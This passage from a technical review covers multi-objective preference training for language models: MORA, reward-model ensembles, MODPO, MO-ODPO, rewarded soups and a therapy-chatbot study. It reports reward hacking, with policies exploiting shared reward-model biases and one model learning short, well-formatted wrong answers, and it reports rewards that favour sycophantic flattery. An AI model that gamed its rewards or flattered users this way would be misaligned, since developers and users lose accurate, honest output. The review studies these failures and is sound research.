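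Their method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites such prompts. It selects safety prompts whose responses average below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness, and another language model merges each one with an unrelated, harmless question in four ways. In one example, the user wants to have a neighbour's legally parked car towed and take the space. The rewritten prompt adds a question about the thinking errors that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. A good reply can now be safe by refusing to help with the car and helpful by answering the question about therapy.

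The model being trained then writes eight replies to each version. MORA drops any version whose replies are all safe or all unsafe, since it needs one of each to form a pair. From the rest, it picks the version with the largest quality gap between the best safe reply and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two replies as the preferred and rejected responses. MORA therefore also tends to produce pairs on which the goals agree, but it does so by changing the question.

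Huang and colleagues replaced the original safety data with 5,856 of these examples. Llama-3 trained on both goals at once reached a harmless rate of 96.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. They report a 4.6% average improvement over the strongest method they compared, based on an average score of 86.67. But the two rates average 87.84, which would make the improvement 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues report the same 86.67 average for reward consistency sampling, which Huang and colleagues did not include in the comparison. MORA's advantage over that method would be about 1.2 points if the two setups match.

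The 4.6% and 23.07% improvements also have different baselines. Xu and colleagues compare their method with training on the original data, while Huang and colleagues compare theirs with a method that already scored 82.0. MORA's gain over training on the original data is about 24 points.

Changing the questions could have left the model worse at handling plain harmful requests, which it no longer saw in training. The model did not get worse on the harmlessness test, which consists of such requests. However, safety training on the rewritten prompts still seems to have reduced helpfulness. A model trained only for helpfulness had a win rate of 77.2%, compared with 73.2% for safety training followed by helpfulness training and 64.4% for the opposite order.

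A larger problem for honesty and empathy is that MORA keeps the two requests separate. Its instructions to the rewriting model require two independent actions, so the trained model learns to refuse one part of a message and answer the other. The discouraged user has only one request, and the sentence that says the plan will fail has to be both honest and kind. Adding a question about how to register a company would let the model be helpful in part of its reply, but the model could still be blunt or flattering about the plan.

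A more suitable rewrite would add details that make a kind and candid reply easier to find. The user might mention already putting savings into the business, or ask what to change before trying again. The model could then show that it understands the stakes while explaining why the plan doesn't work. The plan would still have to be flawed, because making it sound would remove the conflict without teaching the model how to handle it.

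## Ensembles of reward models and the pull towards caution

Better preference data makes a reward model more accurate, but every reward model still overrates some responses, and a policy trained against it will tend to produce them. One safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, so that one model's mistake isn't enough to give a response a high reward. This works fairly well when all the models estimate the same thing, but when they score different goals, this caution may favour replies that are mediocre on every goal.

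Suppose three models give a reply scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If they are an ensemble, meaning they all estimate the same goal, such as honesty, then at least one is badly wrong, and a developer has good reason to distrust the high scores. But in the example of the discouraged user, the blunt reply gets these same scores for honesty, empathy and helpfulness. Models that each score a different goal are better described as a panel, and here all three may be right, because a reply can be honest and helpful without being empathetic.

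### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for ensembles. If $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the scores that $k$ models give a response, the rules are the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

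The penalty is λ times the variance of the scores. For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.67, the lowest score is 0.2, and the penalised score is 0.61 if λ = 0.5.

Averaging the scores still allows a response to earn a high reward because one model greatly overrates it. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but it ignores the other models' scores. The penalty uses all the scores and lowers the reward for responses on which the models disagree.

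Taking an ensemble's lowest score puts a response at a disadvantage only if the models disagree about it more than usual. If five models make independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, their lowest score will be about 1.16 standard deviations below the truth on average. That average drop is the same for every response, so it doesn't favour one over another.

Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a scale. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that preference comparisons fix only the gaps between a model's scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores would fit the comparisons equally well. If one model's scores sit two points below the others', the lowest score will nearly always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by training each model to keep the sum of its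 scores for the two responses in each pair close to zero. A panel needs more than a common zero point, because the developer must also decide which honesty score is as bad as an empathy score of 0.2.

### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgment so that they would have a known right answer. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They optimised against these ensembles with best-of-N sampling, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

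With best-of-N sampling, the ensembles' final results were about 30% better than those of single reward models when the labels were clean and about 75% better when they were noisy. With noisy labels, heavy optimisation against the ensemble's average eventually lowered the true score, while the two cautious rules avoided this. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which significantly reduced the final score.

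Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the five reward models during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the average score, but only about 20% when it also penalised disagreement (λ = 0.1). Without the penalty, the policy apparently moved towards responses that some of the reward models overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

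These results may be too optimistic, because randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular kind of response. Real raters share preferences, such as a preference for long answers, and every model trained on their choices can learn them.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and found a problem that was harder to fix. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used the largest reward models to choose the best of several candidates. The chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90%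 with an ensemble whose members did not. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and using the lowest score did worse overall.

Reinforcement learning then exposed mistakes that all five reward models shared. The share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50% in an assistant trained for helpfulness, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the data had them. Reddit summaries doubled in length. A penalty for disagreement can't prevent this, because the reward models agreed that these responses were good.

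On a third task, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. The ensembles helped little, probably because every member rewarded short summaries. An ensemble can therefore push a model towards saying less, as the rewards did in Lu and Jiang's experiment with news summaries.

### Why more judges add little

Models from different companies should make more independent mistakes than copies of one model. To measure how independent they are, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 items, each with answers from 100 people. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges provide about as much information as

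$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

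Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed and counted the majority's answer as correct. But when the judges compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the result was about the same, at 2.0 effective votes.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward model in an ensemble as an independent draw from the same training process. It proves that as the number of models $n$ grows, their average score approaches the process's own average, and the ideal policy's true performance approaches that of a policy optimized for the process's average, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the process is unbiased, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward. If the models share a bias, adding more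 of them removes the random errors but not the bias. A smaller β then magnifies the bias, as it does any difference in reward.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal a bias they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by showing that different combinations of true quality and shared error can produce identical scores. Suppose five judges all give a flattering reply 0.8 for honesty. The reply might deserve 0.8, or it might deserve 0.1 and all five might overrate it by 0.7. The judges' disagreement is zero in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as a verified answer, to tell the cases apart. Such evidence is sometimes available for honesty but is much harder to get for empathy.

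Afrin and Shihab also tested whether cautious rules select better responses. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10.0% of the problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score, or penalizing disagreement between judges, raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. More than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so every rule usually missed a correct answer when there was one. Five judges together chose correctly slightly more often than a typical single judge. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this is a weak test of what caution could achieve with better candidates.

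### How pessimistic a rule should be

The three rules are closely related. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive them from one formula by imagining an adversary who can shift weight towards the models that gave low scores. The adversary pays a KL cost for doing so, with strength β. The resulting score is

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\right)$$

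A large β penalises shifting weight so heavily that the formula gives the average. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly the average minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two could differ.

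This suggests a default for λ, but it can be too strict. At β = 0.1, the default λ is 5, which would combine scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 into 0.12, lower than any of them. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the models could justify such a low score. An ensemble of five also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71%.

Researchers use nearly the same formula to combine different goals. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a parameter μ in place of β, and its rule also moves from a weighted sum to the worst-performing goal as μ shrinks. *Projection Optimization* (2025) covers the same range with a different family of averages, where an exponent $p$ of 1 gives the ordinary average and −∞ gives the lowest score.

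An ensemble and a panel use the same mathematics, but the justification differs. One low score in an ensemble is evidence that the high scores are wrong, whereas in a panel it shows that the response does badly on one goal, and how much that should count is a question of values.

The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed in this second way. A penalty for disagreement between two such models would lower the scores of both a full answer and a clear refusal, and favour an evasive reply that both models score as passable.

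### The lowest score and the discouraged user

The next table shows what happens in the running example if a developer treats honesty, empathy and helpfulness as three estimates of one quality. It uses the ideal-policy formula at β = 0.1. The two penalised columns use λ = 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N sampling, and λ = 5, the default that Hahami and colleagues suggest.

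| Reply | Average | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 5 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 27% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Flattering | 11% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Bland | 60% | 71% | 96% | 95% |
| Kind and candid | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Under the lowest-score rule, the bland reply gets about 95% of the probability, compared with 60% under the average. Two replies drawn at random are of the same kind 91% of the time, up from 44%. The harmonic mean, a milder rule that PERM uses to combine its three empathy scores, would give the bland reply 92%.

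In this example, using the lowest score doesn't protect the weakest goal, though a developer might choose it for that reason. Under the average, the weakest goal is empathy, at 0.53. Under the lowest score, empathy rises to 0.61, but helpfulness falls from 0.61 to 0.52 and becomes the weakest. The rule protects the lowest score within each reply, which is different from choosing the policy whose weakest goal has the highest average score.

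The rule almost eliminates flattery, which is a clear benefit. It also leaves the relative odds of the kind and candid reply and the bland one unchanged, because the gap between them is 0.3 under both rules. The bland reply gains because the blunt and flattering replies lose nearly all their probability, and the kind and candid reply is too rare to gain much of it.

At β = 0.02, training on either the lowest score or the average gives the kind and candid reply a probability of more than 99%, provided that training samples it. If training never samples that reply, using the lowest score produces a bland model instead of a blunt one. The pull towards blandness is therefore strongest when good replies are hard to find.

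Some cautious methods may also penalise a good reply for being rare. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-N sampling by adding a penalty for unfamiliar responses. In one of its examples, a long, elaborate but wrong mathematics answer scored higher than 99.8% of responses. The method penalised it because it looked unlike the good answers in the training data, while a short correct answer looked familiar. If that data contained few replies that were both kind and candid, the method might penalise them too.

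### Whether experiments show a pull towards blandness

The claim that a cautious rule would make an assistant bland is an inference from invented scores. A search found no experiment that trains a model on different goals, once using the average score and once using the lowest, and then counts the bland replies from each.

The closest test is Lu and Jiang's comparison, which includes the smooth Tchebycheff method. This method favours lagging goals, but Lu and Jiang didn't measure whether it makes responses bland. A preference for balanced scores also can't explain the method's one-token responses on IFEval, because such responses score badly on helpfulness.

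There is better evidence that goals can conflict even when every scorer is accurate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports on models rewarded equally for correct mathematics answers, the right format and a suitable length. In one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 in five steps while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. A larger ensemble for each goal would not have helped, since each score was already accurate.

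Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), raises the weight of goals whose average scores are low, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.9% accuracy before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with AMRP. But formatting was less reliable with AMRP, at 70.2% compared with 94.4% under fixed weights.

AMRP responds to a goal's average score over many responses, so it doesn't reject a reply because of one low score. It could still make an assistant bland. If empathy lagged for discouraged users, AMRP would raise empathy's weight. Among the three common replies, that would favour first the bland one and then the flattering one.

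A more careful design would use caution only within each goal. A developer could train several honesty models, lower the honesty score when they disagree, and do the same for empathy and helpfulness. The blunt reply would keep its 0.9 for honesty if all the honesty models gave it that score, however little empathy it showed. The developer would still have to decide how to combine the three results, and the design would not correct errors shared by all the models for one goal.

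### Giving less weight to rules with scattered ratings

A developer can reduce the weight of scores that seem unreliable instead of penalising individual responses. *ENCORE*, an AAAI conference paper by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), does this for ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination and respecting privacy. Llama3-70B rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. The researchers calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low if nearly all responses get the same rating and high if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale.

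Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though each figure rests on only ten rules. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ is 2 by default, and a smaller value penalises high entropy more. The method needs no training beyond that of the reward model.

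On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small neural network that learned to weight the rules. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%.

This approach makes sense for safety rules that all help to predict one overall judgment, which makes them more like an ensemble than a panel. It is riskier for a quality like empathy. Entropy measures how much ratings vary across responses, not whether judges disagree about the same response. Empathy ratings might vary widely because some replies are much more empathetic than others. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, even though it would be useless for choosing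 between responses.

Li and colleagues support their method with a proof that when a developer learns the weights from preferences, a rule that doesn't rate better responses above worse ones gets almost no weight. The proof doesn't cover every high-entropy rule, because a rule can have high entropy and still separate good responses from bad ones very well.

At the default setting, ENCORE would reduce the weight of empathy but not discard it. Suppose empathy ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale, while each of the other rules gives one rating 94% of the time and a second rating otherwise. Empathy would then get half as much weight as each other rule at the default setting, and about 6% as much with τ = 0.5.

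For the discouraged user, halving the weight on empathy makes the model blunter rather than blander. At β = 0.1, the blunt reply's share rises from 27% to 52%. This may partly be a reasonable correction, since widely spread scores already have more influence on a sum.

The larger risk is that a developer will judge a score's reliability by the wrong standard. ENCORE's case for entropy depends on how well each rule predicts people's overall preferences, but those preferences can be wrong about a particular goal. In Williams's experiment, weights fitted to human preferences rewarded sycophancy. Before reducing the weight on empathy, a developer should check empathy scores against evidence such as whether users felt understood, and honesty scores against verified facts.

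## Training models along a range of trade-offs

Even a developer who trusts the scores has to decide how much weight to give each goal, which is hard to do before seeing how much favoring one goal lowers the scores on the others. In the Pareto-style approach, the developer trains for many trade-offs, plots how each one scores on every goal, and only then picks one.

The simplest approach trains a separate model for every set of goal weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, that means 66 models for three goals and 1,001 for five. *Which Preferences to Train On?* groups the alternatives that take less compute by how many models they require. Some train one model per goal and combine them, while others train a single model that takes the goal weights as an input.

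### Averaging single-goal models

The best-known way of combining models dates from 2023. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, made several copies of one model and trained each copy on a different reward. They then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that make up the network. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on goal $i$, the combined model is

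$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

where the shares $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Changing the shares gives a new trade-off with no further training.

Merging could fail because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as well on every goal as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. A developer could get that average without merging, by sending a share of users to each model. The second is that the merged models lie on the Pareto front. Both hold approximately under simplified assumptions, which are reasonable if the separate models stay close to their common starting point.

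The true front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues compared their soups with models trained directly on weighted rewards. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The two fronts had similar shapes. On news articles, the soups fell short of an ideal point by an area of 0.367, compared with 0.340 for direct training. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. They also merged four models trained as assistants, but all four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, so they formed an ensemble measuring the same goal.

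Later results vary by model. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) merged models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and measured the average percentage change across the three. Rewarded soups improved Llama-3-8B by 9.6%, close to the 10.2% from the best way of mixing the training data. Much of the 9.6% came from one test of needless refusals, where the score rose from 27 to 50. On Mistral-7B, rewarded soups made the average 0.2% worse, while mixing the data improved it by 1.5%.

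Honesty was the goal that fell on Mistral, by 2.4%. This may be because of the separate models, since training Mistral for harmlessness alone lowered its honesty by about 5%, and training it for honesty alone lowered its harmlessness by about the same amount. Yang and colleagues designed a method that filters out noisy parameter changes before merging. It did better, with gains of 15.0% on Llama and 3.4% on Mistral, though honesty on Mistral still fell by 1.1%.

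### A DPO loss for several goals

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains a separate model for each set of objective weights but avoids reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy and uses a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards as the reward.

Suppose the developer has preference pairs for goal $k$, such as empathy, and reward models for the other goals. Solving the formula for $r_k$ expresses the empathy score in terms of the policy and the other scores, and $Z$ again cancels when two replies are compared. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

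$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\bigl(r_j(x,y^+)-r_j(x,y^-)\bigr)\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. Without the last sum, and with $w_k = 1$, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The sum, called the margin, corrects for how the pair scores on the other goals.

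The example of the discouraged user shows the margin's effect. Raters who judge only empathy would slightly prefer the flattering reply (0.9) to the kind and candid one (0.8), choosing it about 52% of the time. Ordinary DPO on those choices would make flattery a little more likely. If honesty and empathy are each weighted 0.5, the flattering reply's weighted total is 0.35 lower, because it scores 0.8 lower on honesty. At β = 0.1, training with the margin then pushes the model to cut the odds of the flattering reply against the kind and candid one by a factor of about 33. The model therefore learns to favour the candid reply even though the raters slightly preferred flattery, but only if the honesty scores are right.

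In theory MODPO has the same ideal policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, so a small β narrows that policy in the same way. In practice MODPO needs less compute. Training a model for safety took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning, while training one to answer long questions took 9.4 and 34.0 hours respectively. With simulated preferences, MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, and better than those from merging DPO-trained models. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to reply.

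Varying the weights doesn't guarantee that some setting will improve every goal, as Tsoi and Dönmez found for honesty on UltraFeedback.

### Stating the weights in the prompt

A single model can cover the whole range if it learns to follow weights given in its prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before each prompt. During training, its method (MO-ODPO) draws the weights at random, the model writes two replies, and reward models score both on each goal. The reply with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. Because the model writes its own replies, the training data reflects its current behaviour. But with only two replies per prompt, MO-ODPO would find rare good ones even less often than an algorithm that samples eight.

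Gupta and colleagues tested small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on chat and on summarising Reddit posts. MO-ODPO produced better trade-offs than rewarded soups and two methods that, like MO-ODPO, specify the trade-off in the prompt. Merging models that had each been trained on one goal with online DPO gave the highest score on each single goal but worse compromises, because each model did badly on the goal it had not been trained for.

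The results depended on how the method drew the weights. On the chat task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summary task, drawing mostly even weights produced a model that stayed near one trade-off, whatever trade-off the prompt specified. Gupta and colleagues avoided both kinds of collapse by adjusting how they drew the weights, but the adjustment that worked differed between the tasks.

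In July 2026, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* reported that MO-ODPO's replies under different weights often had overlapping scores, so changing the weights had less effect than it should. Its method, MI-EPO, adds a second term to the loss that lowers the probability of giving the same reply under another set of weights, drawn for each reply. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of worse outcomes that a front covers, so larger is better.

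| Task and model | Rewarded soups | MO-ODPO | MI-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Alpaca-7B | 1.19 | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| The same two goals and humour, Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 3.12 | 5.84 |

These are large gains, but MI-EPO's second term could work against a reply that suits every setting. A good model would give the discouraged user the kind and candid reply at nearly any setting, but the term discourages the model from repeating a reply across settings.

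### How the methods compare on harmlessness and truthfulness

In their 2026 paper on MORA, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3 for helpfulness and harmlessness with several of these methods.

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Merging DPO-trained models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |

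MODPO beat ordinary DPO on both goals. MO-ODPO was far more harmless but slightly less helpful, so its trade-off isn't clearly better. The table gives one result per method, so it doesn't show how wide a range of trade-offs each can cover.

The researchers also trained models for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence, using two base models and two datasets. In all four combinations, both MODPO and merging gave a higher harmless rate than ordinary DPO but a TruthfulQA score 1.2 to 7.6 points lower. Every model was still more truthful than before this training, so truthfulness did not collapse, but the methods meant to balance the goals traded some of it for harmlessness.

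### What a weighted sum can miss

Most of these methods select trade-offs with a weighted sum, but some replies won't be selected whatever the weights. Suppose a model can give three replies, with these invented scores for honesty and empathy: a candid but cold reply at (0.9, 0.2), a flattering reply at (0.1, 0.9) and a balanced reply at (0.45, 0.45). The balanced reply is never selected, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum.

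If honesty has weight $w$ and empathy has $1-w$, the three totals are

$$0.2 + 0.7w, \qquad 0.9 - 0.8w, \qquad 0.45$$

The first two totals are equal, at about 0.527, when $w$ is about 0.467. At any other weight, one of them is above 0.527. The balanced reply's total is always 0.45, so it never has the highest total, although neither of the other replies beats it on both goals. Max-min selection, which chooses the reply with the highest minimum score, picks the balanced reply because its minimum is 0.45 and the others' are 0.2 and 0.1.

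Researchers who train models usually care about average scores, and a weighted sum misses fewer of the possible trade-offs when scores are averaged. If a policy gives the cold reply 53% of the time and the flattering one 47%, it averages 0.527 on both goals, which is higher than the balanced reply scores on either. In general, if a policy can mix replies in any proportion, the possible average scores form a convex region, and every point on its front has the highest weighted total for some set of weights.

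Real training may leave dents in the Pareto front, because one training recipe doesn't produce every possible mixture. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn how to merge several expert models, aiming to reach the trade-offs inside these dents. Zhou and colleagues list MODPO's weighted sum as a limitation for a different reason, which is that people's real preferences may not combine this way.

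A mixture also differs from a balanced reply because each user gets only one reply. About half would get cold candour and the rest flattery. Each reply's lowest score averages 0.15 for the mixture and 0.45 for the balanced reply. Yet a plot of average honesty against average empathy would show the mixture as the better model.

Mixtures are also hard to control with the objective weights. If the reference model gives all three replies equally often and β = 0.02, the ideal policy gives the cold reply less than 1% of the time at an honesty weight of 0.4 and 92% of the time at 0.5. A developer who trains models in steps of 0.1 would get one model that mostly flatters and another that mostly gives the cold reply, with nothing in between. At β = 0.1, the change is more gradual and the balanced reply keeps some probability.

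This doesn't make max-min selection the right rule, because (0.45, 0.45) describes a bland reply, and the same rule produced a bland model in the example with three goals. A reply that is both kind and candid beats the balanced one under either rule, if training finds it.

### Therapy chatbots trained for empathy and safety

In their study of therapy chatbots, Beikzadeh and colleagues compare several of these methods on goals that include empathy. They first surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them, although they rated all the qualities in the survey as important.

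The researchers turned 150 of the participants' survey responses into personas, which GPT-5 played to rank chatbot replies. The participants did not rate any replies themselves. The base model, Mistral-7B, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. For each post, 50 personas ranked the replies on empathy, safety, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust and patient autonomy. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model for each criterion.

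They first trained models for empathy, alone or together with safety. A different set of 50 personas, again played by GPT-5, compared the models' replies to 600 new posts. Each figure below is a model's average win rate against the six others in the comparison, which included GPT-4o and the untrained base model.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |
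| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Merging an empathy model and a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| DPO with a joint loss for both goals | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| MODPO with equal weights | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Training on empathy and safety together, with either MODPO or a joint loss, beat merging on both goals. The MODPO model was also more empathetic than the joint-loss model and about equally safe. This is good evidence against merging in this setting, but the study tested only one trade-off per method, so it doesn't show how the methods compare at other trade-offs.

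The second experiment trained MODPO on all six criteria. The new model won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, while the base model won 1.1%. But its safety advantage nearly disappeared. In direct comparisons with the base model, the two-goal version had won on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%, whereas the six-goal version won by only about 54% to 46%, which was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra criteria left less optimisation pressure on each one. With equal weights, safety's share would have dropped from a half to a sixth. Safety did not collapse, but a model can lose most of its gain on one goal because the developer adds others.

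### What clinicians thought of the replies

Six licensed clinicians compared the six-goal model with the base model on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the six-goal model on every criterion. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that it received 85% of the clinicians' preferences for empathy, with smaller margins for safety and overall preference. Paid participants on the research platform Prolific also preferred the six-goal model on every criterion, with ten raters for each of 200 posts.

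These checks support the direction of the result but not its size. The personas preferred the trained model to the base model 99.3% of the time. Leaving out ties, a majority of the clinicians preferred it on 70.3% of posts. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians on overall preference 70.3% of the time, more than a typical clinician agreed with the rest (65.5%). But GPT-5 chose the trained model on every one of those posts, so its agreement rate is the same as the clinicians' rate of preferring that model. It doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell when the trained model's reply is worse.

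The clinicians barely agreed with one another either. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 on safety and 0.05 on overall preference.

Honesty is not among the six criteria. The closest equivalent was in a rival model, which the researchers trained on safety and the philosopher Paul Grice's four principles of good conversation. One principle is truthfulness, but the researchers adapted it for therapy to mean authenticity "rather than strict factual accuracy". The personas preferred the six-goal model to this one 65.5% of the time. The researchers didn't test whether either model's replies were true, so the study can't show whether the gain in empathy made the six-goal model less honest.

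### What a plot of average scores hides

A Pareto front shows only what the reward models measure. Suppose the honesty model mistakenly scores the flattering reply 0.8 instead of 0.1. That reply would then score 0.8 for honesty and 0.9 for empathy, while the kind and candid reply scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.8 for empathy. The two would look like equally good trade-offs.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can exploit the scores plotted in their fronts, so they also had a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare the replies. MO-ODPO still won more often than each method it was compared with, by 3 to 15 percentage points. This check is useful, although Gemini may share some of the reward models' biases.

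A front also doesn't show how varied the replies are at each point. One measure used to evaluate MI-EPO is how widely scores vary under the same weights, with less variation counted as better because it makes the model easier to control. On the safety task, MI-EPO scored 0.29 and MO-ODPO scored 0.62. A model that had collapsed into one kind of reply for each setting could score very well on this measure. To detect the collapse, a developer would have to count the distinct kinds of reply at each setting.

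Averages can also hide poor results for a small group of users. If a model scores 0.95 for honesty with most users but flatters the 5% who are discouraged and scores 0.1 with them, its average is still about 0.91.

Someone also has to choose a point on the front. If users set the weights themselves, those who most want reassurance can set the honesty weight to zero, and the model will have learned to flatter them at that setting. A developer who wants to keep honesty above some minimum has to impose that requirement separately.

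## Minimum levels for each goal and gradients that respect conflict

One way to impose such a requirement is to maximise one goal while keeping the others above set minimums, or floors. Floors can be easier to choose than weights. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) question what weights like "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. Another approach keeps the weights but corrects any training update that would improve one goal by harming another.

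### Floors and their multipliers

Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that is honest and empathetic enough on average. If $b_k$ is the floor for goal $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{help}}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] \ge b_k$$

The standard method gives each floor a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which starts at zero or above. The multiplier rises while the goal is below its floor and falls, though never below zero, while the goal is above it. For any given multipliers, the ideal policy is

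$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

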